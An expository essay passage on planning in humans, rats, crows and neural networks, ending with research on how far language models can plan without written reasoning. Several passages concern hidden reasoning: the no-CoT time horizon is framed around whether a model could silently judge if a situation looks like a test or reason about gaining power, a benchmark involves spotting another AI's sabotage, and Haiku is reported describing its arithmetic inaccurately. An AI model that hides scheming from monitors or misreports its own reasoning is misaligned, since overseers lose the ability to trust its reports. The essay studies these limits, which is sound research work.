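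Balaguer and colleagues tested whether people plan journeys station by station or in lines, as in "take the Central Line to Oxford Circus, then the Victoria Line". A station-by-station plan gets more complicated with every station left to travel, while a plan in lines gets more complicated only with every change of line. They therefore measured whether people responded more slowly when more stations or more changes lay ahead.

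Response times increased with the number of line changes. Once the analysis accounted for this, the number of stations made no clear difference. The number of interchange stations where the traveller didn't have to change made no difference either. People were also slower when the best route doubled back on itself, so they had not reduced the map entirely to a list of lines.

Activity in an area on the inner surface of the frontal cortex varied with the number of line changes but not the number of stations. The pattern of activity in this area also differed between lines, although the screen did not show which line the traveller was on. Activity in a second area, towards the side of the frontal cortex, varied with both. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, became more active as people got closer to their destination, but its activity showed no sign of the division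 into lines.

The response times are good evidence that the effort of following a plan depends on how many large steps it has. They are weaker evidence about how people find the plan, because they were measured during the journey, and Balaguer and colleagues could not tell whether people were planning then or remembering a plan they had already made. Brain activity when people first saw the start and destination did not convincingly follow any measure of distance, though there were few such moments to analyse.

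The training also encouraged people to think in lines. The map and the keys showed the lines in colour, and changing lines took an extra key press and a one-second delay. The experiment therefore shows that people use large steps that someone has pointed out to them, but not that they would have found these steps on their own.

### How do people find their own units?

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, removed these hints. Their railway was a ring of ten stations without lines or colours, so only the practice journeys favoured one way of dividing it. Many of these journeys went from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 or from 10 to 7, which might lead people to divide the stations into three groups, 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. The rest had random starts or destinations.

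The researchers then asked 87 people to travel from station 6 to station 1. Both ways round the ring take five moves, but the route through station 5 crosses one boundary between groups, while the route through station 7 crosses two. 58 of the 87 people set off towards station 5.

In a second experiment, removing station 10 made the route through station 7 one move shorter. After similar practice, 53 of 78 people still set off on the longer route. People who had practised only random journeys did not show this preference. Large steps therefore affected which route people chose and sometimes led them to choose a longer one, as can happen with any planner that considers only its options.

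A simpler explanation is that people had learned to associate station 6 with station 5 because they often travelled between them. Tomov and colleagues tested this with another 127 people. They first used practice journeys that favoured different groups of stations but paired station 6 equally often with stations 5 and 7. People came to prefer station 7, as expected if they were grouping the stations. When the practice journeys changed to favour the original groups, this preference reversed.

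Tomov and colleagues also calculate how much effort such groups can save. If a world has *N* places and the planner arranges them in *L* levels, with groups inside larger groups, the time and memory needed to plan grow roughly as

*N^(1/L)* + *L*

For a billion places and nine levels, this is 10 + 9 = 19, compared with a billion for a search through individual places. The 19 covers only a rough plan and the first few moves, and the planner fills in the rest of the route on the way.

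People often group steps by the structure of the problem as well as by the routes they have taken before. Solway and colleagues (2014) argue in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* that dividing behaviour into subtasks lets people store it more compactly and find new solutions more easily. They gave 35 people Tower of Hanoi problems with two equally short solutions. People preferred the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of closely connected positions.

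Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested the idea more widely. In their account, people choose subgoals that minimize the computation needed for planning without making their routes much worse. They worked out the account's predictions for 11,117 small networks of places, then asked 806 people about their subgoals on 30 of them. The account fitted people's answers better than two rival theories did, but the best fit came from a simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes. This is close to the rule of starting options at bottlenecks, which worked well in the four-room grid. People may therefore avoid the hard problem of finding the best options by using a rule that is usually good enough.

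People also simplify what they include in a plan. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people build a *value-guided construal*, a reduced picture of the problem that contains only what is worth the effort of considering. They asked people to plan routes through mazes, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of obstacles that affected their route than of ones they could ignore. This simplification makes each prediction easier without reducing the number of predictions in a row, so people can combine it with larger steps.

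### Replay in the hippocampus

In rats, researchers can observe something that looks much more like a simulation. The rat hippocampus contains *place cells*, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of them at once, researchers can work out which place the hippocampus is representing, which isn't always where the rat is. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, when a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, the represented position sweeps forward along the possible paths. The paths in these sweeps closely match where the rat goes next.

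Similar sequences occur in two main forms. While a rat runs, its hippocampus has a *theta rhythm* of about eight cycles a second. In each cycle, place cells fire in the order of the places they represent, from just behind the rat to some way ahead of it, roughly ten times faster than the rat passes through those places. While the rat rests or sleeps, the hippocampus produces *replay*, faster sequences that accompany ripples, which are bursts of activity lasting about a tenth of a second each.

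Thomas Davidson, Fabian Kloosterman and Matthew Wilson reported in 2009 that replay of long runs moves at about 8 metres a second. At that speed, replay would cover ten metres in 1.25 seconds, a 16-fold compression of the 20 seconds a rat would take running at half a metre a second. Replay covers four metres in half a second, or only four centimetres per neural step if each step takes 5 milliseconds.

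Human replay seems to be somewhat slower. Kuperwajs and colleagues report delays of 40 to 200 milliseconds between simulated states, so half a second is enough for two to twelve states. Researchers have also found a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per state, so half a second isn't enough for even one. This process is probably closer to what people experience as thinking a plan through. Researchers don't know whether the two processes do different jobs.

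Some evidence suggests that these sequences come in pieces. Davidson and colleagues found that a long replay continues through several ripples, and suggested that the hippocampus builds it from shorter sequences. Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found in 2012 that theta sequences also divide a rat's surroundings into segments. But the place cells still go through each piece in order, so a piece is not a single large step like an option. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* describes a model of the hippocampus that can find clusters of places suitable for hierarchical planning. It shows that such a network could represent larger units, but not that replay in animals uses them.

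Replay may also have purposes other than planning, since the hippocampus replays past routes during sleep, when the animal has nothing to decide. Some theories link this replay to planning by proposing that it revisits the places most useful for computing the values of decisions. On this view, replay is partly amortisation, because simulations during rest can improve the animal's later choices.

### Stored predictions and behaviour in animals

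The hippocampus may not need to replay every route. In 2017, Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that place cells store a successor representation, a table of how often an agent will visit each place in the future. A place cell would fire in proportion to how soon and how often the animal is likely to reach the cell's preferred place.

This theory explains why, after a rat has run along a track in one direction many times, its place cells start to fire before it reaches their preferred places. It also explains why a wall changes the firing areas near it, since places on opposite sides of the wall lead to different futures. The evidence is indirect because it shows that the theory fits the recordings, not that rats use the stored predictions to choose.

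Kuperwajs and colleagues place this theory at one end of a range, where a brain finds the long-run consequences of a situation in a single step. At the other end, the brain simulates every step in turn. Planning with options lies between them. A brain could use all three, perhaps with fast look-ups for familiar places and simulation for unfamiliar ones.

It is hard to prove from behaviour alone that animals plan hierarchically. Many animals combine simple actions into longer routines, but an animal can learn a routine without thinking about where it leads. A 2019 study of New Caledonian crows by Romana Gruber and colleagues came closer to testing for such planning. The birds had to use one tool to get a second, then use the second to get food, and each stage was out of sight of the others. The researchers concluded that crows could keep the positions and types of hidden tools in mind while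 planning a sequence.

In this task, getting the second tool is a subgoal, worth reaching only because of what the bird can then do with it. The crows had experience of the separate skills, so the task mainly tested whether they could combine them in the right order. They were like the traveller who already knows how to drive and take a train. The plan is very short, and the experiment doesn't show how many alternatives the birds compared or how long a sequence of steps they could manage.

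### Two models of a planning brain

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) suggest how the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus might plan together. Their model is a recurrent network that learns to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning. At any moment, it can either move or plan by simulating a sequence of its own likely actions, called a *rollout*. The network receives the result as a new input, which changes its internal state, so it may then choose a different action.

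Thinking takes time that the network could have spent moving, so it learns to think only when this is worthwhile. Jensen and colleagues found that the network's pauses helped explain why people think longer in some situations than in others. Its rollouts also resembled hippocampal replay in rats. The prefrontal part of the model controls when a rollout starts and uses the result, while the hippocampus would produce the sequence. The network plans in the thick sense because extra thinking time can improve its choices.

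The network's planning is highly serial because each imagined action depends on the one before, and each new rollout starts from what the network learned in the last. Five rollouts of eight actions each would take 40 predictions in a row.

In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2025), Kristopher Jensen and a different group of colleagues later proposed a network that represents all the moments of a plan at once. The network has separate groups of neurons for where the animal will be after one step, after two steps, and so on. The connections between groups for successive steps encode the structure of the world, so activity for "at the door after three steps" supports activity for places next to the door after four. Information about each reward goes to the groups for the moments when that reward will be available. The network then settles into a pattern that represents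 a possible and rewarding route.

Suppose a plan covers eight moments in a world of 16 places. The network needs 8 × 16 = 128 groups of neurons, one for each place at each moment, and they can all update at once. If each update carries information between adjacent moments, a reward at the end can influence the first move after about eight updates, however many routes the network compares. As in value iteration, a plan that covers more moments needs more updates. The network may also need extra updates to settle on one route.

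DRC, the network that plays Sokoban, also improves many parts of a route at once. Jensen and his co-authors found that recurrent networks trained on planning tasks learned a solution like the one they propose. They built on recordings from simpler memory tasks, in which different groups of prefrontal neurons represented different positions in a sequence. It is less certain that the same arrangement supports planning in animals.

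The two models are compatible. A brain could use the prefrontal network in familiar surroundings, whose structure is already stored in the network's connections, and use hippocampal rollouts in new ones. Both models could also plan longer journeys if each step represented a railway line instead of a station.

### Could a feed-forward network do the same?

A recurrent network that runs for 100 steps computes the same thing as a feed-forward network with 100 layers that all share its weights. A network of about 100 layers could therefore do in one forward pass anything a brain does in half a second, provided each layer had as many units as the brain has neurons and each unit could do what a neuron does. At the same rate, a minute of thought would need about 12,000 layers.

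This argument doesn't strongly support planning in a forward pass, because the experiments gave people much longer than half a second to make a new plan. Travellers in the subway study had up to three seconds at each station, or 600 neural steps. Those on the ring of ten stations had five seconds before they could move, and even the fastest games of four-in-a-row allowed five seconds per move, or 1,000 steps. At the speeds of human replay, four predictions in a row would take between 160 and 800 milliseconds, so a plan for a trip to Berlin might just fit into half a second, but nobody has shown that people can find and compare such plans that quickly.

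Human skill also depends on a kind of learning that feed-forward networks may not reproduce. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks trained to find routes through graphs develop preferences for subgoals similar to people's, so these preferences don't require a brain, but using the subgoals in a plan is a further step. A brain can apply the same connections at every stage of a plan, so what it learns about predicting one journey also helps it predict the next. An ordinary feed-forward network has different weights in each layer, so it may have to learn the same prediction several times to make several in a row. A looped network avoids this by running the same layers again.

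## How far can language models plan without written reasoning?

Most language models aren't looped, so they run each layer only once per token. To measure how much such a model can work out internally, researchers make it answer immediately, for example by telling it to output only the answer or by restricting the format of its reply. If the answer is a single token, such as "Austin", all the serial work must fit into one forward pass. A longer answer allows a few more passes, because the model can use the start of its answer when it produces the rest.

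The model also processes all the tokens of a question in parallel, and its computation at later tokens can use results from earlier ones. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model may already represent Texas at the word "Dallas". For a question of 200 tokens, a model with 26 layers performs 200 × 26 = 5,200 layer computations. But a result from layer 10 of one token is available to later tokens only from layer 11 onwards, so the longest chain of serial steps is still 26 layers.

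Even meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, let a model do more computation in parallel. Researchers have trained networks to use these dots, and on certain tasks the dots helped as much as a written chain of thought. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from them on common question-answering and maths tests.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce part of Haiku's computation using 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word. They could then trace which features led to an output and test the result by changing those features in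 Haiku itself.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, which suggests that it considered rhymes in advance rather than looking for one only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They could also make the line end in "green" by suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green". Making the same change at other tokens had no effect.

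The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for a new word made Haiku end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with the moon casting its gentle light, and adding the features for "green" changed the next line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

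Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. The researchers describe their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and warn that the selection is biased towards cases their tools could explain.

Haiku's plan has a very small scope. The rhyme comes six tokens after the line break, which is two or three seconds of speech, and the only real decision is which word to end on. Haiku finds the words leading up to it as it writes. This comes close to planning in the thin sense, since Haiku represents two possible endings and writes towards one of them. But the experiments don't show that it works out what each ending would require and picks the better one.

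### Planning or improvising?

Other models write acceptable rhymes without choosing them in advance. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions for counting a model as planning a later word. First, a feature must promote that word before the model reaches it. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the planned word, and remove the planned word from the text. If a feature affects the later word only when the model is about to write it, the model counts as improvising.

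Given the carrot poem, Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features met both conditions. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by each pair's second item. The correct program contains "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])", where the 1 means the second item because Python counts from 0. When the model was about to write the comma after "marks", a feature was already promoting the 1, which comes eight tokens later. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the program no longer sorted by the second item.

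Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not clearly classify the other 36. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, this version was planning for both the correct symbol and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the right formula. Training the model to follow instructions therefore seems to improve plans it could already form.

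These two conditions are stricter than a probe, but a model can meet both with fairly weak forms of planning, without comparing alternatives. For example, a program that sorts by a particular item nearly always has a comma in that place, so the model may have learned the comma and the sorting code as parts of one familiar phrase.

Choosing between "a" and "an" tests whether a model plans at least one word ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", the model must already represent "accountant". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was right in over 80 per cent of cases that needed "an". When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the internal features representing the coming noun, the larger models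 got "an" wrong more often. Strengthening those features corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

A model can compute a coming word without writing earlier words that fit it. In one test, some models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen therefore distinguish *forward planning*, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

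In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models planned forward but showed little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words had. The models mostly began the second line without planning a particular ending, then looked back to the first line for the rhyme near the end. A few features did prepare for short phrases such as "in the night".

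### Stored but not used

The first line stays in the model's input, so a model that needs a rhyme for "fright" can look back at that word at any time. It therefore gains little by storing the rhyme elsewhere in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models store it anyway. They used models of many sizes, with up to 70 billion parameters, from the open-weight families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

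Linear probes could predict the rhyming word in a poem's second line from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it, and were more accurate in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this gave the second line the other poem's rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the first line's rhyming word did change the rhyme. These two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but took the rhyme from the first line's rhyming word.

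Gemma-3-27B copies the rhyme to the line break at around layer 30, mainly through five attention heads. The test counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so it doesn't show that Gemma, like Haiku, had picked a particular word.

Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, where nothing like a rhyme constrains the later words. For a token eight places ahead, their probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar limit when models write out their reasoning. A probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy held up further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern. Probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, but these results don't suggest that language models usually prepare whole sentences in advance.

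### How many links can a model follow?

A rhyme tests how far ahead in the text a model plans. Researchers can test how many dependent steps it can take before it answers by giving it a route-finding problem and controlling the length of the route. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped graphs, which are like railway lines of equal length leaving one central station. The model is given the pairs of neighbouring stations and the name of one terminus, and must name the first stop on the route from the centre to that terminus. All the first stops look alike, so the model can do better than guessing only by tracing the connection between the centre and the terminus.

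Xu and colleagues measure depth by the number of links from the centre to the terminus. Working backwards from the terminus takes one fewer look-up than there are links, since the model only has to get back to the first stop. On a line of five links, it starts at the terminus and has to find the fourth stop, then the third, the second and the first. They count the model as successful at a given depth if it does clearly better than guessing for at least one number of lines between two and ten.

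| Model | Greatest depth, answering at once |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 links |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 5 links |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 links |

The small transformer has eight layers and only 1.6 million parameters, so a vast increase in size added very few links. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 on the task, and training helped every other large model at least as much as examples in the prompt did, so seven links may be an underestimate. Models taught to write out the backward search solved graphs with 20 links, the largest number tested, after only 20 training updates.

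These limits come partly from training, not only from the number of layers. In experiments, networks could carry out longer searches than they could discover by themselves. Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the final answer, so a nearly correct method got no credit. Models trained on six, seven or eight links never did better than guessing, but the best of those trained on five links could solve graphs with up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite experiments by Saparov's group in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead when the training included easier examples.

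When the large models failed on graphs deeper than those in training, they usually named a station on the correct line but not the first stop. They had traced the route only part of the way back from the terminus, as expected of a model that runs out of serial steps.

The limit would be the same if each link stood for a journey of several hours. But the prompt listed every link, so the models didn't have to predict where an action would lead, and none of the lines forked. Planning the trip to Berlin requires predicting where actions would lead and comparing the results.

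### Facts that depend on other facts

When a model has to link facts it has learned, its steps are harder to count because it may have taken a shortcut. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can find Texas first and then its capital, Austin, or it can go straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in Haiku, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Haiku was therefore taking both steps, although it also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

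A model can answer many two-step questions without doing both steps. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer correctly without finding the year if its training data often mentions her with the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

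Invented facts rule out shortcuts more completely. Suppose a model learns from one training text that an imaginary Anna is married to an imaginary Tom, and from another that Tom was born in an imaginary town. It has never seen Anna and the town mentioned together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments of this kind with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

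The order of the layers may be part of the reason. A model that finds the first fact in a late layer can't go back to an earlier layer to look up the second, so it needs a copy of the second fact in an even later layer. Real facts may be more likely to be stored in several layers, since they appear in many different training texts.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tested newer models on questions that chain two or three real facts. They did better than older models, but adding another fact still made the questions considerably harder to answer without written reasoning. A person who knows the facts would find most of these questions easy.

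### Measuring thought in human minutes

Greenblatt also proposed a broader measure, the *no-CoT (chain-of-thought) time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that a model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. In December 2025, he estimated it at about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics, and found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

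*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises a much larger study that builds on this work. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The full paper, *Think Fast*, by Gould, Ward and colleagues, covers more than 30,000 questions from 43 sets of tests, or *benchmarks*.

For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

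chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With *h* at three minutes and *b* at 1, the model would solve 75 per cent of one-minute tasks and 20 per cent of twelve-minute tasks.

GPT-5.5, released before GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about three minutes. Ward and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. GPT-5.5's result is close to Greenblatt's for Opus 4.5, but he tested only mathematics, so the models can't be ranked by comparing the two results.

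Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty without using human times, by counting the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, used in a correct attempt out of eight tries. GPT-5.5 could solve half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This figure has doubled every 437 days.

Models improve faster when they can write out their reasoning. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. The trends with and without written reasoning were similar until GPT-4, then separated because most of the later progress came from written reasoning.

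### How reliable are the minutes?

For some benchmarks, the researchers had records of how long people took, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it to estimate the missing ones. Using only the measured times hardly changes the estimated doubling time, which becomes 349 days, but the confidence interval becomes much wider, spanning 166 to 1,883 days.

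There is also little data on long tasks. The main analysis uses benchmarks with short answers, and only one of them has tasks that typically take people more than half an hour. In that benchmark, a model has to recognise sabotage in records of another AI's work. Readers of the study noticed that Opus 4.7 did well on tasks that take people under a minute or about an hour, but poorly on five-minute tasks. A single curve that falls as tasks get longer can't describe this pattern. A person probably needs an hour mainly to read the records, which a transformer processes in parallel.

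The researchers replied that they had repeated their calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and answers. This method, called a *bootstrap*, shows how much a result depends on particular parts of the data. They also varied the human times, which moves some other questions above half an hour. Later, they left out one benchmark at a time. The sabotage benchmark and a few others strongly influenced the results, but removing any one of them did not change the estimated doubling time much.

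These checks support the claim that the horizon has been growing, but they are less useful for deciding what the horizon measures, because a bootstrap draws only on benchmarks the researchers chose. Estimates for individual models are also very uncertain, and the intervals for the newest models run from roughly 20 seconds to an hour. Ward and colleagues project a horizon of about 25 minutes by 2030, but testing that projection would require many more benchmarks with long tasks.

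Adding multi-turn tasks increases the number of long tasks and slightly shortens the doubling time. But in these tasks a model can see the result of each action before taking the next, so its work is no longer confined to a few passes. When writing code, it can also reason in comments or unnecessary lines, though the researchers forbade this.

### Why human minutes don't count serial steps

At the earlier estimate of 200 neural steps a second, with each step worth 14 simple operations, three minutes of human thought would be a chain of 504,000 operations. That is about 30 times the greatest serial depth that Redwood Research found in any open-weight model that reasons in text. GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to perform a chain that long in a few forward passes, so it must reach the answer in fewer steps than people take.

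Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, whereas people usually add the last digits, carry the one, and then add the tens. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described carrying the one.

A model may also recognise a hard problem because it has seen many similar ones. A competition question that takes a student three minutes may need only a familiar trick and a short calculation, and a model that knows the trick can skip the student's failed attempts. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall, though they believe the overall figure mostly reflects reasoning. The distinction between recall and reasoning matters for planning because a stored solution helps only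 in situations similar to those in training.

Conversely, some tasks that take people little time are hard for models without written reasoning. A person with a pencil could probably trace a railway line of ten links in less than a minute, yet no model that Xu and colleagues tested could do so without writing anything down. GPT-5.5, by comparison, solves tasks that take people three minutes half the time. Tracing the line is hard for the models because each look-up depends on the one before, and a new graph contains nothing they can recognise.

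Planning is also only a small part of what the benchmarks test. Gould and colleagues list six domains: mathematics, coding, puzzles, causality, theory of mind (working out what other people know and want) and strategic reasoning. Planning isn't a domain of its own. Some puzzles and strategic questions require a model to compare the results of different actions, but many questions in the other domains don't involve choosing an action. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 can make any plan that would take a person three minutes.

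Ward and colleagues think three minutes of reasoning could be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term reasoning about gaining power. That seems reasonable for a plan the model has to work out from scratch, but a model that already knows the usual steps and their results would have much less to compute.

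## What does extra serial depth add?

If a few serial steps are enough for planning, adding more should help little. In experiments with robots, puzzles and language models, extra steps often help a lot. But a deeper network may also learn better or evaluate each situation more accurately, so a higher score doesn't always mean that it looks further ahead.

### Robots with a thousand layers

Networks that control simulated robots usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang, Ishaan Javali and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024 layers. Their robots had to learn to reach a goal, such as a spot on the far side of a maze, without rewards or demonstrations.

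The method trains a *critic*, which turns a state and an action into one list of numbers, φ, and a goal into another, ψ. Training moves the two lists together if the robot went on to reach that goal, and apart if the goal comes from a different run. The distance between them then indicates how promising the action is:

*score(s, a, g)* = −|*φ(s, a)* − *ψ(g)*|

A second network, the *actor*, learns to choose actions with high scores. The score works like a value function because it accounts for what happens between the action and the goal without simulating it.

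Deeper networks did between two and 50 times as well as four-layer ones, with the largest gains for a human-shaped robot. Adding layers often changed little until a certain depth, where performance jumped. The jump came at eight layers for a four-legged robot in a large maze, and at 64 for the human-shaped robot in a U-shaped maze. With four layers, the human-shaped robot threw itself towards the goal and fell over. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a maze wall.

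In one maze, a four-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. A 64-layer critic's scores reflected the route around the wall. Deeper networks also did better on long journeys after training only on short ones.

These results are good evidence that judging how well an action serves a distant goal can take many serial steps. This fits the theoretical finding that computing a value can need more depth than choosing an action. The results are weaker evidence of planning, because the researchers did not test whether the network represents a route or compares several routes. The benefit of extra layers also depended on the training method, and was small with some standard reinforcement learning methods.

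### Running the same layers again

A *looped network* gets more serial steps from the layers it already has. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers, in which the second and third run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The input passes through eight layers in series, but the network stores only four layers' worth of knowledge because it repeats its layers. It is like a mathematician who gets a year for a problem instead of a minute, but learns no new mathematics during that year. DRC, the network that plays Sokoban, also repeats its layers before each move.

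Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight layers, and the middle four repeat. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. More loops helped most on harder problems, such as school mathematics, while scores on easier questions levelled off after a few. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that the model could use up to 64 loops when answering, although it had rarely run that many in training. Developers can therefore change the number of loops after training, at least within limits, which is a setting that ordinary networks lack.

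The model runs its loops separately for each token. Later tokens can attend to the results, as in any transformer, but the final state for one token does not become the input for the next.

### Passing a thought back instead of a word

A latent chain of thought passes the model's internal state from one step to the next. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, call their version *Coconut*, short for "chain of continuous thought". Training starts with written reasoning, and each stage replaces one more written step with an internal one.

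Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, an old 12-layer model. With six internal steps, the longest serial chain grows from 12 layers to about 84. They tested the model on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of questions about invented categories. Each ProsQA question lists links such as "every A is a B" and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to, so the model has to find a path through a graph.

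| Accuracy | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, without the internal steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

The model in the last row went through the same gradual training as Coconut but answered without any internal steps, and it did nearly as well on ProsQA. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore came from the training and not from the longer chain. In mathematics, the internal steps did help, though less than written ones.

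Hao and colleagues also proposed that one internal state can hold several branches of a search at once. A written token names only one category, so writing it commits the model to one path. When they made Coconut switch back to words after one or two internal steps, it spread its probability over several next categories, and the spread narrowed with more steps.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out how this could happen in *Reasoning by Superposition*. Give each place *v* in a graph its own direction *u_v* in the space of internal states. After *c* steps, the state is an equal mixture of all the places within *c* links of the start:

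*state after c steps* = (sum of *u_v* over all *v* in *V_c*) / √|*V_c*|

*V_c* is the set of places reached so far, and the next step adds all their neighbours at once. A two-layer transformer can provably decide this way whether a path exists. The number of steps it takes equals the number of links in the longest of the graph's shortest paths. For a constant-depth transformer that reasons in writing, the best known guarantee is a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places.

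Storing places as a sum works well for checking whether a place can be reached, because the network only has to represent which places are in the set. The trip from Lyon to Berlin is harder to store this way. Each branch has its own arrival time and remaining choices, and a sum doesn't preserve which time belongs to which branch unless the network has a separate direction for every combination.

### Is it the hierarchy or the repetition?

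Guan Wang, Jin Li and colleagues (2025) designed the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM) with something close to large and small steps in mind. It has two small networks of four layers each. A fast one updates its state several times, then a slow one updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. Wang and colleagues compared this to slow planning and fast, detailed calculation in the brain. After each round, the model produces a complete answer, and it can start another round from where it stopped, up to 16 times. Each round runs six networks in series:

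6 networks × 4 layers × 16 rounds = 384 layers

HRM has 27 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. It solved 55.0 per cent of a set of very hard sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5 per cent of 30 × 30 mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size, answering in one pass, solved none of the sudokus or mazes. Judging by its intermediate answers in the mazes, HRM seemed to explore several routes at once, drop the blocked ones, and then refine what was left.

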